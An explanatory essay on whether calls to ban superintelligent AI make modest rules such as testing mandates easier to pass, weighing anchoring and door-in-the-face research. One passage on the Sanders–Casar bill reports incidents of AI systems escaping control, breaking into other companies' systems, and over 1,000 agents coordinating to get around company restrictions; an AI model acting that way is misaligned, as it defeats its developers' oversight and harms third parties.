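# Do calls to ban advanced AI make modest safety rules easier to pass?

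## What is the argument, and which AI demands does it compare?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies have the money and computers to build them. Several of those companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have responded by proposing laws that differ widely in how much they would stop. The maximal demand, the strictest of these proposals, is to prohibit superintelligent AI or halt frontier AI development, with or without an end date. Modest measures would let development continue under conditions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, obtaining permission before training or release, publishing safety information, or telling the government about very large training runs.

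Some advocates think that calling for a ban on advanced AI makes modest safety rules easier to pass, because a law that only requires testing looks like a sensible middle position while people are arguing about a ban. Critics think it makes such rules harder to pass, because lawmakers will dismiss the demand, stop meeting the people who make it, or start to see a testing law as the first step towards a ban.

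### The argument in full

Supporters of a pause have made this case since 2023, mostly in online discussions among people who work on AI risk, using examples from other movements. In Britain, for example, Extinction Rebellion demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, which made the official target of 2050 look mild. On this view, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, makes people with less extreme demands look more reasonable.

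At its strongest the argument goes like this:

1. People judge a policy partly by comparing it with the other policies on offer, and legislators also judge it by what they expect to happen if they reject it.
2. While nobody of note asks for a ban, a testing mandate or a licensing rule is the strictest proposal in sight, and opponents can call it extreme.
3. A visible and serious call for a ban adds a stricter proposal to the comparison. It also moves the starting point of the debate, from "companies may build this unless someone shows that it is dangerous" to "nobody builds this until someone shows that it is safe".
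4. Legislators and companies who reject the ban therefore resist modest measures less, because these now look moderate, or like a concession, or like the cheaper way out.
5. The call for a ban does not do as much damage to modest measures as it does good.
6. So modest measures pass more often, or in a stronger form, than they would have if nobody had demanded a ban.

The second half of premise 3 matters because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so their reaction to a rule depends heavily on what they compare it with. A testing mandate is a loss for developers compared with business as usual, but a gain compared with a ban on training the next model, because the mandate would allow them to train it.

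Premise 5 usually goes unstated, and most critics target it. An opponent of a mild reporting rule can point out that its sponsors have allies who want to shut the industry down. The argument holds only if such attacks hurt the rule's chances less than the effect described in premise 4 helps them. Premise 6 is hard to test because it compares what has happened since 2023 with what would have happened without the pause campaign, which nobody can observe.

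### The demands, from strictest to mildest

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill in the US Congress to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit developers from building or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that violated it would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals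 up to 20 years in prison.

That definition is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system would only have to match people to meet it. Axios noted that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought its abilities might already amount to artificial general intelligence. Depending on how a regulator read the text, the permanent ban could cover models very similar to those already on sale.

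ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators in several countries, wants the ban to be global. Its American page gives no date or condition for lifting it. The group drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences for developing AI that can neutralise or circumvent human authorities to the point of seriously damaging national security. It would also curb the precursors to such systems. Bills like this, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law.

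Other campaigners want a ban with conditions for ending it. The best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The statement does not specify who would judge either condition, and it sets no technical limit that a developer could use to check its own compliance.

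The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has drafted a detailed treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without risks such as human extinction (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Its limits are based on the amount of computation in a training run, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI, 2026, *Summary*). That is less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which was the first of about 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-grade AI chips (roughly half a million dollars' worth at 2025 prices), or the equivalent, would have to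 move them into monitored facilities.

A pause differs from these bans mainly in that it stops the training of frontier models in general, whether or not anyone thinks the next one will be superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute added that it did not mean to stop AI research as a whole or the use of products already on the market. By the institute's count, 31,810 people signed the letter, and 134,015 had signed the later statement on superintelligence.

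PauseAI (2025) drops the six-month limit and asks for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The pause may become permanent. An earlier version of the proposal, PauseAI (2024), said that if nobody ever learns to make such systems safe, nobody should ever train them.

Licensing, the strictest of the modest measures, requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. The Sanders–Casar bill includes one current proposal for it. Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

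A testing mandate is a smaller demand, because developers must test their models for dangerous abilities but need not wait for a licence. The leading example in Congress is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind it. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The sponsors also present those standards as a way to avoid differing state regulations, which gives companies their own reason to want the bill.

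Compute reporting is milder still, because a developer only has to tell the government about training runs above a set amount of computation and can then continue. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted officials to track "large pools of computational capability". MIRI wants similar measures as early steps toward its treaty. In its sketch, the United States and China would first track chips at home and then notify each other of major training runs, long before either accepted a cap.

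Industry has also proposed legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would forestall stronger rules later. The FRONTIER Act was therefore one of three proposals that autumn, stricter than Anthropic's draft but more moderate than the ban bill. If the ban bill made the FRONTIER Act look moderate, Anthropic's draft could have offset that effect by making it look strict.

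The order from strictest to mildest is rough, because a narrow ban on superintelligence might leave a company free to train next year's model, while a six-month pause would stop work already under way. Many of the texts also contain several demands. The 2023 letter combined its pause with requests for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. PauseAI's proposal includes an international agency that would approve training runs and deployments, and the Sanders–Casar bill has provisions ranging from prohibition to licensing. If a legislature adopts audits after receiving such a text, it may have chosen them as a milder alternative to the ban, or it may have supported audits regardless of the ban.

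### Four ways it could work

Premise 4 gathers up several routes by which a ban demand might help, and they do not require the same things.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or proposal, the anchor, to pull later judgements and offers towards it. If anchoring happens in lawmaking, an opening demand for a ban would make the final bargain stricter, even when everyone expects the ban to fail.

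Reciprocal concession depends on people feeling that they owe something to someone who has just made a concession. Psychologists study it with the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then presents a smaller request as a concession.

A contrast effect occurs when a more extreme proposal or group makes another look more moderate. Here the two requests can come from different people, so PauseAI could ask for the halt and a think tank could ask for the audit.

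The threat of a harsher law works by appealing to a company's interests. The company accepts a testing mandate because blocking it would make the harsher law more likely, so the threat works only if that law has a real chance of passing.

These requirements can conflict. To use reciprocal concession, a group has to be willing to back down from its demand in public, but it will struggle to make a convincing threat if it has told everyone it will back down.

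### What the Overton window does and does not explain

Advocates often sum up this argument by saying that a ban demand "shifts the Overton window". The window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that people treat as acceptable in public debate at a given time. Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, often uses the idea. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she argues that fights for civil rights "require nudging that window", and that people forget how they used to think once it has moved.

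Elmore has fairly strong evidence that the window on AI has moved. When the American pause campaign began, AI safety experts in Berkeley told Elmore that a pause was nearly impossible, both technically and politically. About three years later, in June 2026, Mitt Romney, the former Republican presidential candidate, called extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority. The same week, the White House used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced model, which Elmore counts as a partial pause.

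But saying that the window moved means only that people now accept what they used to reject, which leaves the cause open. The pause campaign may have caused the shift, but so may events, which legislators themselves cite. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, relies on recent incidents in its case for the ban. In these incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. It also cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions.

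Even where the campaign moved opinion, it may have done so by plain persuasion. Someone who hears a pause advocate explain the danger, and believes it, will probably want testing laws too. The campaign would then have helped, but not because its demand was extreme. An equally loud campaign for testing laws, with the same warnings, might have done as well. The distinctive form of the argument holds only if the demand helps *because* it goes further than the measure that passes.

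### A side effect, or a reason to ask?

Calls for a ban could make modest measures easier to pass without it following that people who want modest measures should call for a ban, though people tend to conflate the two claims. A think tank that wants audits may benefit from PauseAI's existence but lose its own access to legislators as soon as it calls for a ban too. If it does not want a ban, asking for one would also raise a question of honesty.

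Most people now calling for a ban say they want one, so they are not following the second piece of advice. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives a global halt to frontier development as the aim and an international treaty as a way to reach it. ControlAI rejects policies that leave the extinction risk in place, including moratoriums on data centres. A group that only wanted an extreme demand to make a testing law look modest would have little reason to reject such a moratorium.

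But they do not always ask legislators for everything they want. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation of the group's work in Britain, describes briefings that warn members of Parliament about extinction and then ask them to publicly support binding regulation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI favour an eventual halt but want governments to begin with an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development if they ever decide to. They expect that even people who doubt the need for a halt could support building the switch. In both cases the campaigners state their large aim openly but make the smaller request first, whereas door-in-the-face starts with the larger request.

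## Does an extreme opening demand pull the final deal towards it?

When two people haggle over a price, an extreme opening offer usually pulls the final price towards it if they reach a deal, but they reach one less often than after a moderate offer. Researchers have measured both effects mostly in negotiations over a single price between two people who both want to trade. Whether demanding a ban would affect an AI bill in the same way depends partly on why first offers influence the final price.

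### How an opening figure becomes an anchor

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the pull of a first number on later judgments, in 1974. As Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014) note in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, the effect occurs even when the first number is arbitrary, and researchers have found it in property valuations and judicial verdicts as well as negotiations.

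Anchoring has two main explanations. According to the first, insufficient adjustment, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it only until they reach a figure that seems plausible. A buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 may think the price too high and work downwards, but will probably stop too early. According to the second, selective accessibility, the anchor changes which facts come to mind. The buyer thinks about what could justify $750,000, remembers the large garden and the oak floors, and then finds a price near that figure reasonable.

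A call to ban superintelligence might lead a legislator to support strict testing of AI systems in two ways. The legislator might start from the ban and consider progressively weaker rules, stopping at a strict testing mandate before reaching a weak one. Or the legislator might think of reasons that would justify a ban, such as AI systems breaking into other companies' networks, and then find strict testing sensible. The second process is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion.

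*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) adds a third explanation, that an ambitious offer makes the person making it look powerful. The recipient infers that someone who asks for so much must have good alternatives, and so offers more. In two experiments that asked participants what had gone through their minds, only this explanation worked as predicted. Contrary to the other two explanations, buyers who had received higher offers reported fewer thoughts about the upsides of what they were buying, and felt that they had moved further from the seller's figure.

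Questionnaires may be a poor way to study processes that people are not aware of, so these answers do not refute the older theories. But insufficient adjustment has faced other challenges. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor. The effect of first offers is much better established than any explanation of it. If the effect depends largely on perceived power, a ban demand from a small volunteer group should shift the final deal less than the same demand from a senator.

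### What the bargaining experiments found

Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 measured effects from 90 studies, which had 16,334 participants in total. Negotiators who made the first offer got better terms than those who waited (g = 0.42). First offers and final terms also rose and fell together (r = 0.62). Ambitious first offers led to considerably better terms than moderate ones (g = 1.14), which is the most relevant comparison for a ban demand.

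The measure g is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. If sale prices had a standard deviation of $1,000, a g of 0.42 would mean that first movers did $420 better on average, and a g of 1.14 would mean a gap of $1,140. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship between two quantities and 1 means a perfect rising one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.62 between first offers and final terms means that about 38% of the variation in final terms goes along with variation in first offers.

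Ambitious offers also led more negotiations to end without agreement (g = −0.42) and left the other side less satisfied with the outcome and the relationship (g = −0.40). The gains in the previous paragraphs cover only negotiations that reached agreement, because the others had no final price to record.

The published gains are probably too large, because journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones. When Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this, the advantage of moving first shrank to between 0.32 and slightly below zero. Two correction methods also reduced the gain from an ambitious opening from 1.14, one to 0.56 and the other to 0.32, and the 0.56 estimate was no longer clearly different from zero. Three other methods showed no need to correct that gain. The estimated drawbacks hardly changed under any method, although the figure for impasses comes from only seven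 studies.

In the first of their own experiments, 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and were told to pay no more than $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million, and then refused every bid below that figure. Higher openings drew higher bids, and the effect was stronger on the last bid than on the first. Buyers who faced higher openings also thought the talks were more likely to fail and saw less basis for a future relationship. Three of the four openings were above the buyers' limit, which suggests that an offer can influence bids even when the other side could never accept it.

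Still, someone might pay $36 million for a factory. Psychologists disagree about how anchors that nobody could believe affect estimates. Wegener and colleagues (2001) reported that very extreme anchors moved people's estimates less than moderate ones did. Mussweiler and Strack (2001) argued that people first correct an impossible figure to the nearest believable one, and then anchor on that. On the first view, a demand that legislators consider absurd would pull less than, for example, a demand for strict licensing. On the second, it would pull about as much as the strictest law they find believable, and making it more extreme would add nothing.

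Both papers dealt with estimates of facts, where nobody has a stake in the answer, so neither settles what happens in a negotiation. A demand can also become more believable over time, as the demand for a pause seems to have done since Elmore began campaigning for one.

### When the other side walks away

Most bargaining experiments have little money at stake, but eBay has records of people trading their own goods. Under its "Best Offer" system, a seller lists an item at a price and a buyer can propose a lower one, which the seller may accept, refuse or counter. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 26 million of these negotiations and found that lower opening offers went with lower final prices, in a linear relationship. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) used the same data and estimated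 that an opening offer lower by 10% of the list price went with a final price lower by about 8% of the list price.

The risk of an impasse followed a different pattern, which ESMT Berlin (2023), Schweinsberg's business school, divides into three zones:

| Buyer's opening offer, as a share of the asking price | What happened to the risk of impasse as offers got lower |
|---|---|
| 100% to 90% | It fell |
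| 90% to 20% | It rose steadily |
| Below 20% | It levelled off |

Schweinsberg and colleagues weighed a lower price against the risk of losing the deal, and put the buyer's ideal opening offer at 80% of the list price. The ideal ranged from 33% to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it, and how much the buyer minded losing the deal, so it was often ambitious but rarely outrageous.

These eBay figures don't establish how much of the outcome the offers caused. Of about 26.5 million negotiations, 11.8 million ended in a sale, and only those have a final price. A seller who accepts a very low offer may have been unusually keen to get rid of the item, so the low price may partly reflect which sellers stayed in the sample. Some evidence comes from a field experiment in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, in which researchers sent 3,586 offers to eBay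 sellers. The sellers accepted 1,550, rejected 644 and countered the rest, and they were more likely to accept higher offers.

A ban offers almost nothing to a company that wants to train its next model, so it would be near the bottom of the table, if it can be placed there at all. If politics showed the same levelling-off below 20%, a group that already wanted an indefinite halt would run little extra risk by asking for a permanent ban, because most people who would walk away over the ban would already have done so over the halt.

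Many negotiations fail even though some price would suit both sides. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen estimate that for the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

An extreme opening demand can prevent a deal partly by causing offence. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended recipients and caused some to walk away. Powerful and weak negotiators were equally offended, but the weak ones left. Of the reactions measured in the experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, anger was the most important in explaining how likely people thought a deal was.

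The finding about power may not be good news for pause campaigners. Frontier AI companies and committee chairs are powerful, so a ban demand might annoy them without stopping them from negotiating, but a powerful opponent can stay in the talks and still defeat a bill. Weaker participants, such as a small think tank or a junior legislator who had hoped to broker a compromise, may be the ones who leave.

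People can also respond to an extreme offer by moving away from it. Phys.org's *Research shows the first offer in a negotiation can have a significant impact* (2021) describes a bargaining game over $10 in which players took low offers as disrespect and sometimes made spiteful counteroffers. According to Lee and Loschelder, who studied why people decline to negotiate, extreme first offers can also offend people enough to keep them from negotiating at all. The political equivalent would be a policymaker who refuses to meet a group after hearing what it wants.

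### How much risk is an ambitious opening worth?

The argument for demanding a ban is that modest measures will then pass more often or in a stronger form. Anchoring is a reason to expect only that a law will be stricter if it passes, but the evidence on impasses suggests that laws might pass less often.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these effects trade off. Suppose a moderate opening gives campaigners a 60% chance of a law worth 4 points to them, an ambitious opening would produce a law worth 5 points if it succeeded, and having no law is worth 0. The moderate opening is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points on average. If the ambitious opening has a chance *p* of producing a law, it is worth 5*p*, which is more than 2.4 only when *p* is above 48%. The ambitious opening is therefore better on average only if its chance of producing a law is less than 12 percentage points lower than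 the moderate opening's.

The general rule is that the ambitious opening pays when

*p*<sub>ambitious</sub> > *p*<sub>moderate</sub> × (value of the moderate law ÷ value of the ambitious law).

If anchoring is weaker than the published averages, and an ambitious opening raises the law's value only from 4 to 4.4, the law's chance of passing has to stay above about 55% for that opening to be worthwhile.

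The result also depends on what happens if the bill fails. If failure left useful state laws in force, worth 2 points, the moderate opening would be worth 3.2 points on average, and the ambitious one would need only a 40% chance of success to match it. If failure instead allowed a weak industry bill to pass, which campaigners rated at −2 because it blocked stronger rules, the ambitious opening would need about a 51% chance to match the moderate one.

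The numbers in an experiment by Teichmann and colleagues are less arbitrary, although they come from a bicycle sale. The 213 participants imagined they were selling a bike for $160 and received an offer of either $120 or $80. Those offered $120 expected to settle at about $136 on average and put the risk of impasse at 34%. Those offered $80 expected to settle at about $116 and put the risk at 59%.

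Going by the sellers' expectations, a buyer who thinks the bike is worth $160 has a 66% chance of saving about $24 by offering $120, which is worth $16 on average. Offering $80 gives a 41% chance of saving about $44, worth nearly $18, so the low offer is slightly better. But a buyer who thinks the bike is worth $200 has more to lose if the sale falls through. The $120 offer is then worth about $42 on average, and the $80 offer only about $34. The $80 offer is better only for buyers who value the bike at less than about $167.

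By the same reasoning, an extreme opening best suits the campaigners who value modest measures least. Those who think even a basic testing mandate would prevent serious harm would lose a lot from an impasse, so they have a stronger reason to open moderately. ControlAI rejects policies that leave the extinction risk in place, so by its own standards it would lose much less if a modest bill failed.

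### From one price to a whole bill

Applying these results to lawmaking assumes that it is similar enough to a sale, which researchers have hardly tested. Of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis, 366 came from imagined scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises, and Petrowsky and colleagues list political negotiations among the real-life settings that future research should study.

A house sale can come down to a single price, but an AI bill has to settle which companies it covers, what they must test, who sees the results, what the penalties are, and whether states can pass their own laws. The meta-analysis found that first offers had less effect on final terms when there were more issues to negotiate. The average effect, combining its different measures, was 1.17 with one issue and 0.71 with three or more. In Petrowsky and colleagues' second experiment, on the sale of a café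 with several issues to settle, a high opening again moved people's offers, but less than it had in the sale of the plant.

Anchoring still occurs in negotiations over several issues, and impasses might be less common because the parties can trade one issue for another. The FRONTIER Act makes such a trade by pairing audits with uniform national standards. But every study of impasses in the meta-analysis used a single issue, so that evidence can't show whether extreme demands do less damage in complex talks.

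Another difference is that in the experiments, the person who makes the first offer is also a party to the deal. PauseAI would be an outsider if the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act bargained with AI companies over audits, and the meta-analysis deliberately left out anchors from third parties. An outsider's demand might still have some pull, since even arbitrary numbers can affect estimates. It might also cause less offence, because legislators who resent PauseAI have no obvious reason to punish the sponsors of a different bill. But the demand would make PauseAI look powerful, which would do little for the sponsors.

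The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to the experiments, because the same sponsors propose both a permanent ban and a system of federal approval. If the sponsors dropped the ban and kept the approvals, opponents would receive a concession from the people they were bargaining with, which could influence them separately from any anchoring.

The biggest difference is probably that many participants in lawmaking are happy to have no deal. An eBay seller wants to sell, but a company that opposes a testing mandate can keep training models if the bill dies, and a legislator who dislikes regulation has achieved something by blocking it. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) found that even the tasks researchers use to study impasses push negotiators towards agreement. Max Bazerman, a negotiation scholar at Harvard, has similar doubts about the advice to open aggressively. According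 to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, he points out that some studies excluded failed negotiations from their results, and that research participants may want an agreement more than real negotiators do.

The experiments therefore probably understate how often an extreme opening would end without a deal if the other side were content with the status quo. Such an opponent may even find a ban demand useful as an excuse to stop negotiating over a bill they never wanted.

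Campaigners also often face many of the same legislators again when a failed bill returns in the next session, whereas 357 of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis came from one-off encounters. Maaravi and colleagues studied the longer-term effects of extreme opening offers. They told some student buyers to open with one in a negotiation over a plant, and these buyers paid 19.9 million shekels on average, compared with about 21.5 million for the others. But their sellers were less willing to do business with them again, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the other sellers. In a second experiment, where negotiators could make many deals in a market, extreme opening offers caused more impasses, took up more time and reduced total profits.

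The sellers were reluctant because they had got poor deals, and the tactic itself did not seem to add any resentment. A legislator who rejected a ban and then passed an audit rule on acceptable terms might therefore not resent the people who had asked for the ban. The lost time is harder to dismiss, because legislatures have few days for debate and could have passed something else in a session spent on a doomed proposal.

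Negotiators can also make the opposite mistake of opening with less than the other side would have given, which Petrowsky and colleagues call mis-anchoring. If companies would have accepted independent audits, a campaign that asked only for compute reporting could end up with a weaker law than it could have won. The Program on Negotiation recommends making the first offer more confidently when you know more than the other side about what both could accept. Campaigners outside a legislature usually know less about this than the party leaders who count the votes, so they risk asking for too little as well as too much.

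Anchoring seems most likely to carry over to the numbers in an AI bill. A legislature that wants companies to report large training runs has to choose a threshold, and most legislators have no intuition for how much computation is a lot. If they have already heard MIRI's proposed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, they might choose a lower threshold than they otherwise would, which would make the law cover more models. The Sanders–Casar bill's maximum sentence of 20 years could similarly raise the penalties in a milder bill. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition and contains no figure that legislators could adjust from. There is no natural halfway point between prohibiting a technology and auditing the companies that build it.

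## Does refusing a ban make people readier to grant a smaller request?

People who have just refused a large favour are somewhat more likely to grant a smaller one, at least when the same person asks for both within a short time. This is called the door-in-the-face effect. Anchoring could influence a legislator who has merely heard of a demand for a ban, but door-in-the-face requires the legislator to refuse the ban and then see the requester retreat to a smaller request. Campaigns for a ban on AI rarely include both steps.

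### The zoo experiments

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975 with three experiments. Their assistants stopped people on a university campus and asked them to volunteer as chaperones for young people from a juvenile detention centre on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some people first got a much larger request, to work as an unpaid counsellor for two hours a week for at least two years, and the assistant asked about the zoo after they refused.

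| Experiment | What came before the zoo request | Agreed to the zoo trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They refused the two-year job | 50% |
| 1 | They heard about the job and the trip together | 25% |
| 1 | Nothing | 16.7% |
| 2 | They refused the job when the same person asked | 55.5% |
| 2 | They refused the job when a different person asked | 10.5% |
| 2 | Nothing | 31.5% |
| 3 | They refused the two-year job | 54.1% |
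| 3 | Someone asked for a favour about as small as the trip | 33.3% |
| 3 | Nothing | 33.3% |

The first and third experiments each had 72 participants, in groups of 24. The second was smaller, and its percentages correspond to 10 of 18 people, 2 of 19 and 6 of 19.

Cialdini and colleagues attributed the results to reciprocal concession. When the assistant drops the request for a two-year job and asks only for an afternoon, the other person sees this as a concession and feels obliged to make one in return. They can only answer yes or no, so the only way to concede is to say yes.

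They considered whether two hours might sound like very little in contrast to two years, but two results count against that explanation. If contrast were the cause, hearing about the two-year job should have been enough, but people who heard about both options together agreed only half as often as those who had refused the job. It also shouldn't matter who asks, yet agreement fell from 55.5% to 10.5% when a second person made the two-hour request.

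The third experiment tested whether people give in just because someone keeps asking. Two small requests in a row worked no better than one, so persistence probably isn't the explanation. But this was the weakest of the three results. If the technique had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large between the first group and the other two about 9% of the time, and psychologists usually want that figure below 5%.

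### Is the concession what matters?

In *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) pointed out that in a concession, the requester gives something up and the other person faces a less demanding request. To separate the two, they had callers phone students and ask them to volunteer at a mental health agency. The analysis covered 77 students, excluding 10 others who had agreed to the first request.

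In one version, the second job took as long as the first and mattered as much to the caller, but the caller described it as easier for the student, and 78.9% agreed. In another, the second job was no easier, but the caller admitted that filling it would be less useful to the caller personally. Only 40% agreed, which was not clearly different from the 28.6% who agreed when they got only one request. With the usual sequence of a two-year request and then a two-hour one, 76.5% agreed. The students apparently cared about how much the job demanded of them and not much about the caller's sacrifice.

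Miller and colleagues therefore thought that Cialdini's group had dismissed contrast too quickly. People may have to consider a large request on its own, and refuse it, before they compare a smaller one with it, and they may have no reason to compare requests from people who seem unconnected. This version of the contrast explanation fits the 10.5% result, but it is no more helpful to a campaigner who hopes to benefit from another group's demand, because it too may require both requests to come from the same source.

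Other explanations don't involve bargaining. People who refuse to help a good cause may feel guilty, worry that they look callous, or feel that they have broken a social rule about helping those in need. Agreeing to the smaller request could then be a way to make up for the refusal. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, tested this idea on 168 women at the University of Provence, in four groups of 42. A charity volunteer first asked for help every weekend for at least a year and, after the refusal, asked for help on a single Saturday.

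The ordinary version of the technique raised agreement from 28.6% to 52.4%. When the volunteer said, while making the large request, that they understood why some people couldn't accept, only 31.0% agreed to the single Saturday. When the volunteer said they found a refusal hard to understand, 73.8% agreed. The retreat from a year of weekends to one Saturday was the same in all three cases, so the size of the concession can't explain the differences, but guilt or embarrassment could.

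If people agree to the smaller request because refusing the first made them uncomfortable, a ban demand may not have much effect. Legislators routinely turn down requests, and one who refuses to ban superintelligence may be happy to say so to voters and local employers. A tactful campaigner might also ease the discomfort by saying, "I realise you can't support a ban, but would you consider a testing mandate?" Telling the legislator that refusal is incomprehensible might work better in that meeting, but a campaigner, unlike the charity volunteer, may need another one.

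### How big is the effect?

A large replication supports the basic finding. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the third experiment at the University of Cologne, using the same requests. According to Genschow's summary, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the team approached 410 people, nearly six times as many as in the original. Agreement to the zoo trip was 51.3% after people refused the two-year job, 29.6% after a request about as small as the trip, and 37.9% when the trip was the only request. Genschow and colleagues calculated that a gap as large as the one between 51.3% and 37.9% would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

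Of the 410 participants, 317 were women, and all had been willing to stop and talk to a stranger, so they may have been unusually helpful. Genschow and colleagues took the result as support for reciprocal concession. The result does count against persistence as the explanation, but guilt, or the second request seeming less demanding, would produce much the same figures.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe, covering the first 35 years of research on the technique, found a smaller effect. Across 78 comparisons, the technique had a small effect on whether people said yes (r = 0.126). Across 39 comparisons of what people then did, such as handing over money or turning up, the effect was even smaller and not clearly different from zero (r = 0.052). In University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance*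 (2012), Feeley complained that marketers and campaigners had adopted the technique without checking whether people kept their promises.

Newer evidence supports the door-in-the-face technique slightly more. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) covers more comparisons and reports statistically significant effects of r = 0.14 on what people say and r = 0.08 on what they do. If half of all the people asked agree, an r of 0.14 means that about 57% agree when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't. An r of 0.08 means 54% against 46%. The gap in Cialdini's first experiment, between 50% and 16.7%, corresponds to an r of about 0.35.

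The difference between agreeing to a request and acting on it matters in politics, because a legislator can tell a campaigner that testing sounds sensible and then vote against the bill. Still, if the eight-percentage-point increase carried over to votes, it would add about eight in a chamber of 100 members, enough to decide many close contests.

The review also found that the technique works better on students than on other people, which is a bad sign for using it on legislators. In the same review, the effect on what people say was larger when few would have agreed to the small request anyway. The technique might therefore suit a testing mandate with little support, but hardly one that most legislators already like.

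### From a campus to a legislature

Nobody appears to have published a test of door-in-the-face on legislators, in lobbying, or with policy requests. The study closest in name is Wiener's *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, a field experiment on how American state legislators respond to women's organisations that ask for a meeting. Women in office were twice as likely as men to respond to a simple request. Wiener didn't put a larger request before the smaller one, but the study shows that researchers can run this kind of experiment on legislators. In a similar experiment, researchers could ask some legislators to support a ban before asking them to support a testing mandate, and ask the others only about the mandate.

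Without such a test, the best guide is to compare AI campaigning with the conditions under which the technique has worked.

The technique requires someone to ask the legislator for a ban and be refused. Many legislators will only hear of the demand in the news, which makes them more like the people in Cialdini's first experiment who heard about the counselling job but didn't have to turn it down. Of those 24 people, 6 agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 4 of the 24 who got only the small request. Even a face-to-face briefing may not produce a refusal. ControlAI, for example, asks the members of Parliament it briefs for binding regulation rather than a ban.

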